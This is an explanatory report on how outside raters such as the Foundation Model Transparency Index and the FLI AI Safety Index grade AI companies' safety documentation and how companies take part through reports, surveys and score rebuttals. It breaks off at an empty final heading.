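# How AI companies take part in outside grading of their safety documentation

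## Who grades AI companies' safety documents, and how the companies take part

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how they test those models, limit their use and govern themselves. A *model card* or *system card* accompanies a new model and describes what the model can do, where it fails and what tests the developer ran. A *safety framework* specifies which dangerous capabilities the company will look for, the thresholds at which it will act and the safeguards it will then apply. A *usage policy* sets out how customers may use the model. Governance documents cover the company itself, such as who reviews a model before release or how an employee can report a safety problem. California, New York and the European Union have started to require some of these disclosures by law, but companies still control most of what outsiders can read.

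A *rater* is an outside body that scores AI companies on their safety documentation or the practices behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists among its peers SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The two raters that have gone furthest in asking companies to take part are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), with its AI Safety Index (the FLI Index), and the academic team behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI).

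One argument for outside grading is that companies leave information out of their own documentation. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) cite the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI openly declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset. Companies say they withhold such details to protect trade secrets or prevent misuse. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the same companies acknowledge enormous risks from their models, and that social media has shown how much harm can build up while a widely used technology develops out of public view.

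Omissions are also hard to notice in a single document, such as a system card, but checking ten companies against the same list shows what each left out. An *index* turns such a list into a score by breaking a broad idea like transparency into many small criteria, or *indicators*, and combining the results. In the FMTI team's first index, the best company satisfied 54 of 100 indicators, but 82 were each satisfied by at least one company. So for 28 of the 46 indicators the leader missed, a competitor already disclosed the information, which makes it harder to argue that disclosure was impossible.

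### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which many other products depend. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they created it because companies in the field were becoming less transparent. By the third edition, the team also included researchers from Berkeley, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A board whose members include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan advises on how to design the index and present its results.

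The team scores each company on its flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure. Every indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory answer. Each yes earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 100 and all indicators count equally. For example, disclosing how much water the final training run used counts as much as disclosing the company's risk thresholds. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion.

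Safety documentation is only part of what the FMTI covers. Its 100 indicators in 2025 fall into three domains: *upstream* (34) covers the resources used to build a model, *model* (30) covers its properties, capabilities, risks and release, and *downstream* (36) covers its use and effects. Data and compute account for 29 of the indicators, and usage data and economic impact for another 12. By a generous count, 34 cover risks, safeguards, monitoring, rules of use and accountability.

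A point also means only that the company disclosed something. A developer that publishes alarming results from its risk tests can earn the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) notes that open companies don't necessarily make better models than secretive ones.

The FMTI team has gathered evidence differently in each edition. In 2023 it relied on *desk research*, which is evidence a rater collects from public sources without the company's help. In 2024 it required a *company report*, a document in which the company answers the indicators one by one. The team calls this a transparency report. In 2025 too few companies sent one, so the team wrote the missing reports itself.

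| Edition | Companies scored | How the team gathered evidence | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Its own search of public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 company reports; 6 reports by the team, from public sources | 41 | 95 |

The mean scores are a poor measure of change over time. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies include information in their reports that had not been public before. In 2025 the team rewrote most of the questions: 55 of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were revised and 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. A company used to earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the last stages of development. The drop from 58 to 41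 therefore reflects harder questions and a different set of companies, as well as some companies disclosing less. Wan and colleagues found, for example, that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was among the highest.

### The FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. FLI asks a panel of experts how responsibly each company behaves, whereas the FMTI team counts disclosures. The web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists four editions, dated November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The first edition covered six companies, the December 2025 edition (FLI's *AI Safety Index*, 2025) covered eight, and the July 2026 edition covers nine. The July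 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, including two new indicators on how a company responds to major safety incidents and how it handles military use of its models.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers, bug bounties |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use |
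| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, measures and treats risk, and who is responsible |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and the company's record with whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, stance on legislation |

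The Safety Frameworks domain deals with documents, but much of the rest of the grading relies on other evidence. A company's benchmark results come from tests that other organisations run on its models, and the panel may learn from journalists how the company treats whistleblowers or deals with the military, regardless of what it has written on those subjects.

FLI's staff compile the evidence on each company into grading sheets and give them to the panel. In 2026 the panel had seven members, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng of Renmin University; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that suit their expertise. In each of those domains, they give every company a letter grade against an absolute standard and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

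FLI converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each Safety Frameworks indicator would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator for only 1/60. Reviewers don't have to weigh them evenly, though. FLI keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can see the averages and the evidence but not how much the reviewers disagreed. The FMTI team, by contrast, publishes its score and justification for each indicator.

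The overall letter grades also deserve some caution, and the numerical scores are a better guide to whether anything changed. The published results fit a rule that rounds each score down to the nearest letter grade. OpenAI's score fell only from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, but its grade dropped from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI got an F with 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D-, and Anthropic got a C+ with 2.66, nearly a B-.

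The two indices can rate the same company quite differently. Anthropic came first in the FLI Index in both of those editions. In the 2025 FMTI it was in the middle group and earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points, because it disclosed almost nothing about its data and compute that the team would credit. These results are compatible, since a company can publish a detailed safety framework and still keep its training data secret.

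### Three ways to take part

A company can *submit a report*, which is the most demanding way to take part because the company has to address every indicator and clear the answers with its own lawyers and engineers. The FMTI team introduced this option in 2024 and kept it in 2025, when companies had four weeks to write the report and could ask for two more. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, half as many as the year before.

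A company can also *answer a survey*, which is a narrower way to take part. The rater relies mostly on desk research and sends the company questions about what the public record lacks. FLI has used a survey since its first edition. The 2026 version had 35 questions, on topics such as whistleblower protection, outside testing before release and the use of models inside the company, and five of the nine companies answered. The panel considers the answers when grading, and answering is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so not answering can hurt a company's grades in two ways.

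The remaining way to take part is to contest a *draft score*, which the rater shows to the company before making it final. The company may object, correct or clarify during a *response phase*. The FMTI has had such a phase from the start. In 2023 it was the only way to take part, and eight of the ten companies contested something. In 2025 the team sent draft scores to all 13 companies, so even the six that had submitted no report could contest theirs. That year's response phase raised scores by nearly ten points on average. FLI describes its July 2026 method as four steps (choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence, grading), none of which lets companies contest a draft grade, though it does offer an address for feedback and corrections.

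Some of the information a company supplies through these routes is already public, so getting it from the company only saves the rater time. Information that was not public is a *new disclosure* if the rater publishes it and a *confidential submission* if the rater does not. Anyone can read a new disclosure and judge whether the rater scored it fairly, but readers have to trust the rater's judgement of a confidential submission because they cannot see it.

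The FMTI team publishes the reports that companies send in, and FLI publishes their survey answers in full. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the press release for the December 2025 edition, Cumming (2025) called the answers critical new information for the public. FLI concedes, however, that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

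That concession matters because all this help comes from an interested party. Nobody outside the company can reliably say how much compute a training run used, or what monitoring applies to a model that only employees can use. But the company also has the most to gain from a high score, and the press reports the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) named the company that came first in the July 2026 index and the three that failed. A company that helps with its own grading can supply facts that no search would turn up, but it can also choose flattering wording and press only the objections that would raise its score. Wan and colleagues found that in the 2025 FMTI, companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more over their disclosures scored considerably higher. The raters may have had better evidence about these companies, or open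 companies may be more willing to take part. The companies' effort may also have earned them points that less engaged companies deserved just as much. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

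## Deciding whether public documents are enough

A rater that relies on desk research alone gives companies no chance to describe themselves too favorably, but it has to find all the evidence itself. If it misses a document, the company gets the same score as if the document didn't exist. The FMTI team ran its first edition this way and published its search procedure, so outsiders can see what a careful search involves.

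### How the FMTI team searched in 2023

For the first edition, Bommasani and colleagues accepted only information that the companies themselves had made public by 15 September 2023. They recognised that customers and governments may know more, but they wanted to measure what the public could learn. They searched as follows:

1. They listed the main documents about each company's flagship model. The list for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 entries, including the technical report, the usage policies and the pricing page. The list for Amazon's Titan Text had three.
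2. They chose keywords for each indicator and looked for them in the listed documents.
3. They searched the company's website through Google for the model's name plus each keyword, and read the first ten results. For GPT-4's energy efficiency, they searched openai.com for "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien". They used a private browser window so that Google wouldn't tailor the results to the person searching.
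4. They stopped searching once they found one piece of evidence that settled the score by itself.
5. If they still knew nothing about how a company distributed its model, they tried the product itself or its documentation.
6. They noted the source of each piece of evidence and linked to an archived copy, in case the company later changed the page.

Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 company-indicator pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). Some disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked relevant information, even though both followed the same procedure.

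Errors in a search like this mostly lower scores, because one good document is enough to earn a point, but researchers can't be sure a zero is right until they have looked everywhere the document might be. Companies could point to public evidence that the researchers had missed. The eight that contested scores gained only 1.25 points on average, which suggests the search had missed little that would have changed a score.

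### Why the team replaced the search

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) explains why companies were asked to write reports instead of having researchers search for public information. Companies scatter information across the internet, so the researchers may have missed some of it. The information they found often addressed an indicator only indirectly, so scoring it required more judgement. Searching also gives companies no opportunity to disclose anything new. Most fundamentally, according to the paper, searching added a lot of work to each edition.

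The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that hosts the index, illustrates the problem of indirect evidence. It is one of the reports that the FMTI team wrote itself in 2025, and it quotes terms under which xAI may use people's feedback, such as a thumbs-up on one of Grok's answers, to develop and improve its service. Lawyers write such terms to keep the company's options open. A scorer who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on that feedback has to decide how to interpret "may", whereas an xAI engineer could answer the question.

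The team expected company reports to be complete because companies know their own models best and have a strong incentive to argue for themselves. That expectation is plausible for facts that earn points, but the incentive gives a company no reason to volunteer facts that would count against it.

The team also expected direct answers to make scoring less subjective. But the two scorers agreed on 85.3% of pairs in 2024, almost the same as the year before. Some of the companies were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but agreement should have risen more if vague evidence had caused most of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 89.4% in 2025, when the team had rewritten the indicators and compiled nearly half of the reports itself. Clearer indicators may have helped more than answers from the companies.

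The 2024 scores can't show how much the 2023 search missed, because much of the rise came from unpublished information that no search could have found.

### What searchers miss

The best measurement comes from the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues looked for evidence on the six companies that sent no report (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) by searching company websites, model cards, research papers, code repositories and regulatory filings, much as the team had in 2023. A Chinese-speaking member handled documents that Alibaba and DeepSeek had published only in Chinese.

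In parallel, the team ran an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which was also one of the models under review. The team gave the agent each indicator's definition, criteria and example answer. The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator, refining them as it went, and could extract text from PDF files. Like the human searchers, it was restricted to official company sources. The agent also proposed a score for each indicator, but the team used only its evidence and explanations and assigned all the published scores itself.

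Team members then judged, for each indicator, whether the humans and the agent had found about the same information or one had found more. The table gives the average number of indicators per company, with the range across the six companies in brackets.

| Domain | Indicators | Humans found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 2.8 (0–8) | 0.5 (0–1) |
| Model | 30 | 2.5 (0–5) | 3.8 (2–5) |
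| Downstream | 36 | 2.7 (1–5) | 8.7 (3–14) |
| All | 100 | 8 (4–16) | 13 (8–17) |

The agent did better than the human search for five of the six companies and tied with it for Alibaba, where each found more on 16 indicators. So a team of specialists, after weeks of work, had an incomplete picture on about one indicator in eight. That is a minimum, because the comparison can't detect documents that both searches missed. The test also wasn't independent, since the same team did the human search, built the agent and judged the results.

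The humans did better on upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because the relevant facts are deep inside a few long documents, such as model cards, which a searcher has to read closely and understand. Downstream facts tend to be simple but scattered over many pages. This is a problem for anyone grading safety practices by hand, because human searchers missed the most in the downstream domain, which includes many of those practices, such as bug bounties, incident reporting, enforcement of usage policies and whistleblower protection.

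The human searchers' errors were mainly *false negatives*, meaning that they missed relevant information. The agent made those too, but it also returned *false positives*, which looked relevant but weren't. Its answers were much wordier than the team's, which made them more likely to include irrelevant material. Telling relevant results from irrelevant ones often took deep expertise, so an agent saves a rater time on searching but adds work on checking.

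The 13 richer finds per company also don't translate into 13 points, because extra evidence changes a yes-or-no answer only if it crosses the threshold. Suppose the humans find a page stating that a company suspends abusive users, and the agent also finds a blog post describing how. Neither page satisfies an indicator that requires statistics on enforcement. Extra evidence also leaves the score unchanged when the humans already have enough to award the point.

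xAI's result suggests that many of the finds were like this. The agent found more than the humans on 13 indicators, yet xAI finished with only 14 points in total. Unless the human search had earned xAI almost nothing, most of those 13 finds can't have added a point. The comparison doesn't give the exact number, because the team merged both sets of evidence before scoring.

### Whether hard-to-find information is public

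In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues worried that their search had missed some public information, but they also questioned whether information is transparent if a systematic and laborious search doesn't find it. If it isn't, a search that misses a document may still produce the right score. Ordinary customers won't run dozens of keyword searches and read ten results for each, so they will probably miss what the researchers missed.

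This view has some merit, because a rater that gives full credit for anything published anywhere rewards companies for burying bad news. A company could put an alarming test result in the appendix of a long PDF and earn the same point as a competitor that put it on the first page of its system card.

If information counts as public only when searchers can find it, a company's transparency depends on who is searching. The 2025 agent found material that the specialists had missed, so a company could become more transparent just because search tools improved, even if it published nothing new. Some misses are also the searcher's fault. If the researchers search for "energy" and the company writes about "electricity", the miss is due more to the choice of keyword than to the company.

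It makes more sense to judge whether a fact is public separately from how easy it is to find. A rater can give credit for a buried fact and link to the source, as the FMTI team does, so that readers can see how hard it was to find. It can also award points for putting information in one place. The 2023 index did this in a small way, with two indicators for centralised documentation, one covering the model itself and the other covering documentation for those who build on it. The 2025 list has no indicator with either name.

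### Raters that rely on published material

SaferAI avoids most of the search problem by grading only one document per company, its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The frameworks totaled a little over 100 pages, so the researchers could read all of them. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published the quotes and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

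In its first round in 2024, SaferAI considered everything the companies had published. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope partly because companies that publish more might score better for that reason alone. They also consider a framework a formal, ongoing commitment, whereas a model card or research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended tests for unknown risks in a 2022 paper. If its current framework doesn't mention them, a rater can't tell whether the company still runs them.

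This choice affects the rankings. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Both raters relied on public material, so raters who use only public documents can still disagree widely if they read different ones.

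SaferAI's scoring process, as described, has no stage at which companies supply evidence or review their scores. However, SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it shows that a rater can have ties to a company it grades even when companies take no part in the grading.

AI Lab Watch was a much smaller operation. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and scored each company on "public information on what they're doing". He replaced the scorecard in May 2025 and, according to a later note on the site, stopped maintaining it as of September that year. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw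 the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

It is less clear whether he consulted companies than whether SaferAI did. At launch he asked readers to tell him what was wrong or missing, and company employees could have responded. He also published a list of *Questions for labs*, but neither the invitation nor the list shows that a company supplied evidence or checked a score.

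### The case for and against asking nobody

The best argument for using only public evidence is that the grades then reflect what outsiders can read. A company's private explanation of a vague policy may satisfy the rater, but it doesn't help a customer or regulator who has only the policy. Stelling and colleagues make a version of this argument. They chose criteria for practices they believe companies should document publicly, so they are comfortable giving a low score to a company that may have good practices but doesn't describe them.

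Public evidence also makes grades easier to repeat. Anyone can open the archived pages behind a 2023 FMTI score and check whether they would have awarded the point. Grades are also easier to compare over time. If SaferAI applies the same criteria to a revised framework and the score falls, the new text must be weaker by those criteria. When companies contribute evidence, a change in the score may only mean they put more or less effort into answering. Grades based on public documents can go out of date quickly, though. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

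Equal treatment is a less certain advantage of using public documents. A search applies the same rules whether or not a company would answer a questionnaire, but a keyword search works better on a company with one tidy website and English documentation than on one that spreads its policies over several sites and languages. Grading a single type of document, as SaferAI does, comes closer to treating companies alike.

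Missing some documents is the most obvious drawback of grading without asking the companies, but probably not the most serious. A second searcher or an AI agent can reduce the number missed, and the small gains from rebuttals in 2023 suggest that few missed documents change a score. Labour is a bigger problem for a broad index. Wan and colleagues estimate that collecting over 1,000 disclosures takes months of expert time, and someone has to repeat the work for every edition.

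A better search can't show whether a company that published nothing about a practice also did nothing. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek 0% for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon. Those companies may have had no plans, or plans they didn't publish. *AI Safety Policies*, a rapid review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, took points off Amazon because its policy didn't mention model cards. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but it doesn't show whether Amazon used model cards.

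Published promises can also overstate what a company does. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A rater that reads only frameworks would give xAI credit for that commitment without noticing that the company had broken it.

Whether public documents are enough depends on what the grade is meant to measure. They are enough to grade a framework as a written commitment, because the rater can read all of it. They can also support a score for everything a company discloses, provided the rater searches more than once and treats any zeros as provisional. They aren't enough to grade what companies do internally, which requires evidence from people who know, and those people often work for the company.

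## Asking companies for information through reports and surveys

A rater seeking information from inside a company has to decide whom to write to, what to ask, how long to wait and what to publish. The FMTI's company reports and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) survey reflect different choices.

| | FMTI company report | FLI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the request | The company's leadership | Each company, by e-mail, with a link that staff can share |
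| What the company answers | 100 indicators, mostly about one flagship model | 35 questions, mostly multiple choice |
| Time allowed | Four weeks, plus two on request (2025) | Less than 44 days (2026) |
| If the company skips a question | It usually gets no point | FLI allows it, and the panel decides what to make of the gap |
| Publication | The team publishes the report once the company has approved it | FLI publishes every answer after grading |

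The reports cover more topics, but the survey covers its topics in more detail. The FMTI has one indicator on whistleblowing, which a company satisfies by disclosing a policy that protects whistleblowers. FLI asks 16 questions about that policy, including who may investigate a complaint against senior managers. FLI's survey has no questions about training data or energy use.

### Preparing a company report

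The FMTI team starts by writing to a company's leadership. For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues approached 19 companies in December 2023 and January 2024, and 14 agreed to take part. In 2025 the team contacted 23. Writing to leadership makes sense for a request this broad, because the answers come from several departments and an engineer can't require the legal team to help.

The company then chooses the flagship model that its report will describe. Bommasani and colleagues advised companies to consider which model had required the most resources, had the most advanced capabilities and had the greatest effect on society. These criteria can point to different models, and the company makes the final choice. In 2024 Microsoft chose Phi-2 and Mistral chose Mistral 7B, both small models that anyone could download. Nothing suggests that either company was trying to raise its score, but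 a company could choose the model it is most comfortable discussing. Picking an open model brought some advantage, since the median developer of an open flagship scored 5.5 points higher that year than the median developer of a closed one.

Choosing a model early also means the grade may describe an old one. In the December 2025 edition, OpenAI's report covered o3 and Google's covered Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, 2025). FLI had a similar problem that month. It stopped collecting evidence on 8 November and warned readers that its grades didn't reflect OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. Companies now release models so often that a rater who gives them several weeks to answer can't expect to grade the newest one.

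Next, the company answers the indicators one by one. In 2025, Wan and colleagues worded many of them so that a company could answer with a short list, such as its five largest sources of licensed training data or the five largest government contracts for using the model. A company doesn't have to compile a complete inventory, and the scorers can easily see whether it has answered.

Other indicators combine several requests. To earn the 2025 point for "data laborer practices", a company has to explain how it pays the people who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. In 2023 and 2024 the team had separate indicators for wages, locations and protections. A company that disclosed only locations could earn one of those three points, but under the new wording it may get nothing.

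The deadline has to leave companies time to check their answers. Engineers may know what data went into a model, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could face liability if it reveals that the data contained copyrighted, private or illegal material. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to review those answers first. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal processes for the 2024 edition, which should make later reports less work. Internal review also makes the answers more reliable as official statements, though probably less candid than what an engineer would say in conversation.

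The 2024 edition took about six months from the first letters to publication. Companies wrote their reports in February, the team scored them in March, and the companies responded in April. Each company then validated its report and approved its release, so it could withhold anything it had shared by mistake.

### Which answers earn a point

For the 2024 indicator on carbon emissions, AI21 Labs reported that building its flagship model had emitted the equivalent of 200–300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported 207 tonnes. Bommasani and colleagues cite both figures as examples of new information. AI21 Labs gained six points that year on the seven indicators about computing and its environmental effects.

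Anyone can roughly check such a figure. AI21 Labs also reported using 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Dividing the emissions by the electricity gives about 0.35–0.39 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is normal for a grid that burns a fair amount of fossil fuel. In the 2025 paper, Wan and colleagues give the emissions as 2–300 tonnes, which looks like a typing error, because at two tonnes the electricity would have been about a hundred times cleaner. The check can't show that the original figures are true, though, since AI21 Labs supplied both.

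A company can also earn points by stating that it doesn't do something. Seven of the 2024 indicators were about the people who create or label training data. Microsoft, Mistral and the group behind the StarCoder model (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) disclosed that they used no such workers outside their own organisations. Companies earned 50% of the points for these indicators on average, but only 36% without those three. The three must therefore have earned nearly all seven points each, so a short statement was enough to earn points on wages, locations and labour protections.

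Companies that left out a similar statement got no points. Another group of indicators covered *mitigations*, which are measures a developer takes to make a model less likely to cause harm. Several developers of open models had taken no model-level mitigations and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, often missed the points for these indicators because they didn't explicitly say they had taken none.

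This is a sensible way to score transparency, because a customer who knows that a model has no built-in safeguards is better off than one who has to guess. But a developer that admits to having none can outscore a competitor that has some but doesn't describe them.

The form can't make a company disclose more than it wants to. AI21 Labs and OpenAI were each scored on the same model in both 2023 and 2024, against the same indicators. Both companies wrote their own reports in 2024. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. OpenAI had started from a higher score but still had plenty of points left to earn.

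The published 2024 reports also mark where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point, so anyone writing a later report can see the threshold. This helps transparency but also makes it easier to write answers that barely pass.

### What FLI asks

FLI sent its latest survey by e-mail on 20 April 2026. Employees could share the link with colleagues and fill in the survey over several sittings. FLI asked respondents to be concise and factual, invited them to link to public documents and told them not to include anything confidential because it planned to publish all the answers. Some companies needed reminders. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said of Mistral that "we reached out many, many times" (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

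FLI's survey has 35 questions, as FLI describes it, plus a box for comments. However, the instructions to companies give the number as 34, and the counts in the section headings also add up to 34. The section on external testing has seven questions, but its heading lists six. The headings are the same as in the December 2025 edition, so FLI probably added a question and forgot to update them.

| Section | Questions | Examples of what FLI asks |
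|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 16 | Whether the policy protects former employees, and whether contracts stop people from raising safety concerns |
| External testing before release | 7 | Who tested the model, how long they had access and whether they may publish their findings |
| Internal deployment | 3 | Whether outside testing came before most staff could use the model, and what monitoring applies |
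| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Whether the company released the same version it tested, and how many people work on safety |

Nearly half the questions are about whistleblowing, although only three of the index's 37 indicators cover it. This is reasonable for a survey meant to fill gaps, because companies usually don't publish their rules for handling internal complaints. FLI also defines its terms in the whistleblowing section, such as "covered persons", the people whom a company's policy explicitly protects when they report a concern in good faith. Without that definition, one company might count everyone allowed to use its hotline and another only those it promises not to punish.

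A company could skip the whistleblowing section by stating that nothing had changed since the previous year. Google DeepMind and Z.ai did this and answered up to 15 fewer questions, but readers have to find the earlier edition to learn what the companies' policies contain.

FLI was less careful to specify which model it was asking about. It asked about external testing of each company's most capable public model, but listed older ones, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI answered about GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind answered about Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic pointed to documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. The list also had no model for Mistral, which FLI was grading for the first time. Google DeepMind wrote the model's name beside several of its answers, and FLI could have required every company to do that.

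FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, 44 days after the e-mail, and gave the material to its reviewers the same day. It needed some of that time to put the answers into the grading sheets, so the companies it surveyed had about as long to answer 35 questions as the companies in the FMTI had for 100.

### Asking who pays the testers

Companies often hire outside organisations to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release. A tester that depends on the company for money may hesitate to report bad results. In December 2025, FLI's reviewers complained that these testers weren't truly independent and urged Google DeepMind not to choose and pay them selectively.

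For 2026, FLI changed its survey to ask about this directly. Question 17 asks whether the company commissioned tests from independent organisations, which it defines as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Question 18 then asks the company to describe its relationship with each tester it has listed, covering:

- financial ties
- governance ties
- material commercial dependency, meaning that the tester relies on the company for a significant part of its business

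FLI wanted to record all outside testing and judge the testers' independence separately. But a company that follows the definition in question 17 would leave out any tester with financial ties, so it would have little to report under question 18.

OpenAI gave a fairly specific answer to question 18. It sorted testers by the type of tie they *didn't* have:

| Tester | No financial ties | No governance ties | No commercial dependency |
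|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| METR, a nonprofit | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Apollo Research | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Irregular | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| SecureBio | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

Gaps in OpenAI's answer suggest that it has financial ties to Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, and that the three organisations may depend on its business. OpenAI added that it gives testers free credits for its models when they need them, and that it doesn't consider these a financial incentive. The answer is incomplete, because none of its lists include Gray Swan or FAR.AI, which OpenAI had named as testers under question 17. But because the answer names organisations, readers can spot the omission and ask about it.

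Google DeepMind's answer to the same question was evasive. It had named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers, but it didn't describe its ties to them. Instead, it wrote that all its testers go through a "due diligence process to ensure their independence". It also acknowledged paying for evaluations and said the payments don't depend on the results. Readers still can't tell how much any of the three organisations relies on Google's money.

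Anthropic and Meta have no published answer to question 18, although both had reported outside testing. The gap is notable for Meta, whose list of testers included Scale AI. Wan and colleagues refer to a "major acquisition of Scale AI by Meta" in 2025. FLI had asked only for testers without financial or governance ties, so Meta either overlooked this definition or read it very generously.

### How the answers reach the reviewers

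FLI's staff copy the survey answers into each domain's grading sheet, next to the evidence they have found themselves. For every indicator, the sheet gives its scope, FLI's reason for including it, and the evidence on each company. Staff highlight the survey answers so that reviewers can distinguish a company's own claims from other evidence, such as a newspaper investigation. The reviewers also receive the complete survey results.

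Most sections of the survey clearly match a domain. The answers about whistleblowing are relevant to Governance & Accountability, and those about external testing are relevant to Risk Assessment. The questions on internal deployment match an Existential Safety indicator about monitoring and controlling models that employees use. The remaining answers are relevant to several domains.

Each sheet ends by describing what the grades mean. In Information Sharing, an A requires "detailed, verifiable disclosures", while a company that offers "limited or curated" information gets a C. A reviewer who follows this scale should rate OpenAI's answer about its testers above Google DeepMind's, though a single answer is only a small part of the evidence for a domain.

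Some survey answers seem to have led to specific criticism. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished their work only after the model was in broad use inside the company, and FLI recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". OpenAI also reported no written requirement to notify outside authorities when a model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk, and FLI recommends that it commit to doing so. The reviewers could have learned some of this elsewhere, but their recommendations closely match the answers.

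Companies have an incentive to skip questions when a candid answer would expose them to criticism. OpenAI gave reviewers two clear admissions to criticise, while a company that skipped those questions gave them nothing as concrete. To encourage candid answers in the next edition, reviewers would need to judge a skipped question at least as harshly as an admission.

Reviewers don't have to accept a company's favourable answers. FLI asked whether companies had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most tasks, safe and controllable. Meta answered that it had a public plan and linked to its safety framework, but the panel still gave it an F for Existential Safety. The link let the reviewers read the framework themselves, and they may have found it inadequate.

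Graders can also compare a company's answer with what others report about the company. FLI considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about the company. A survey that asked only about the policy would not have revealed this enforcement.

### How wording affects the answers

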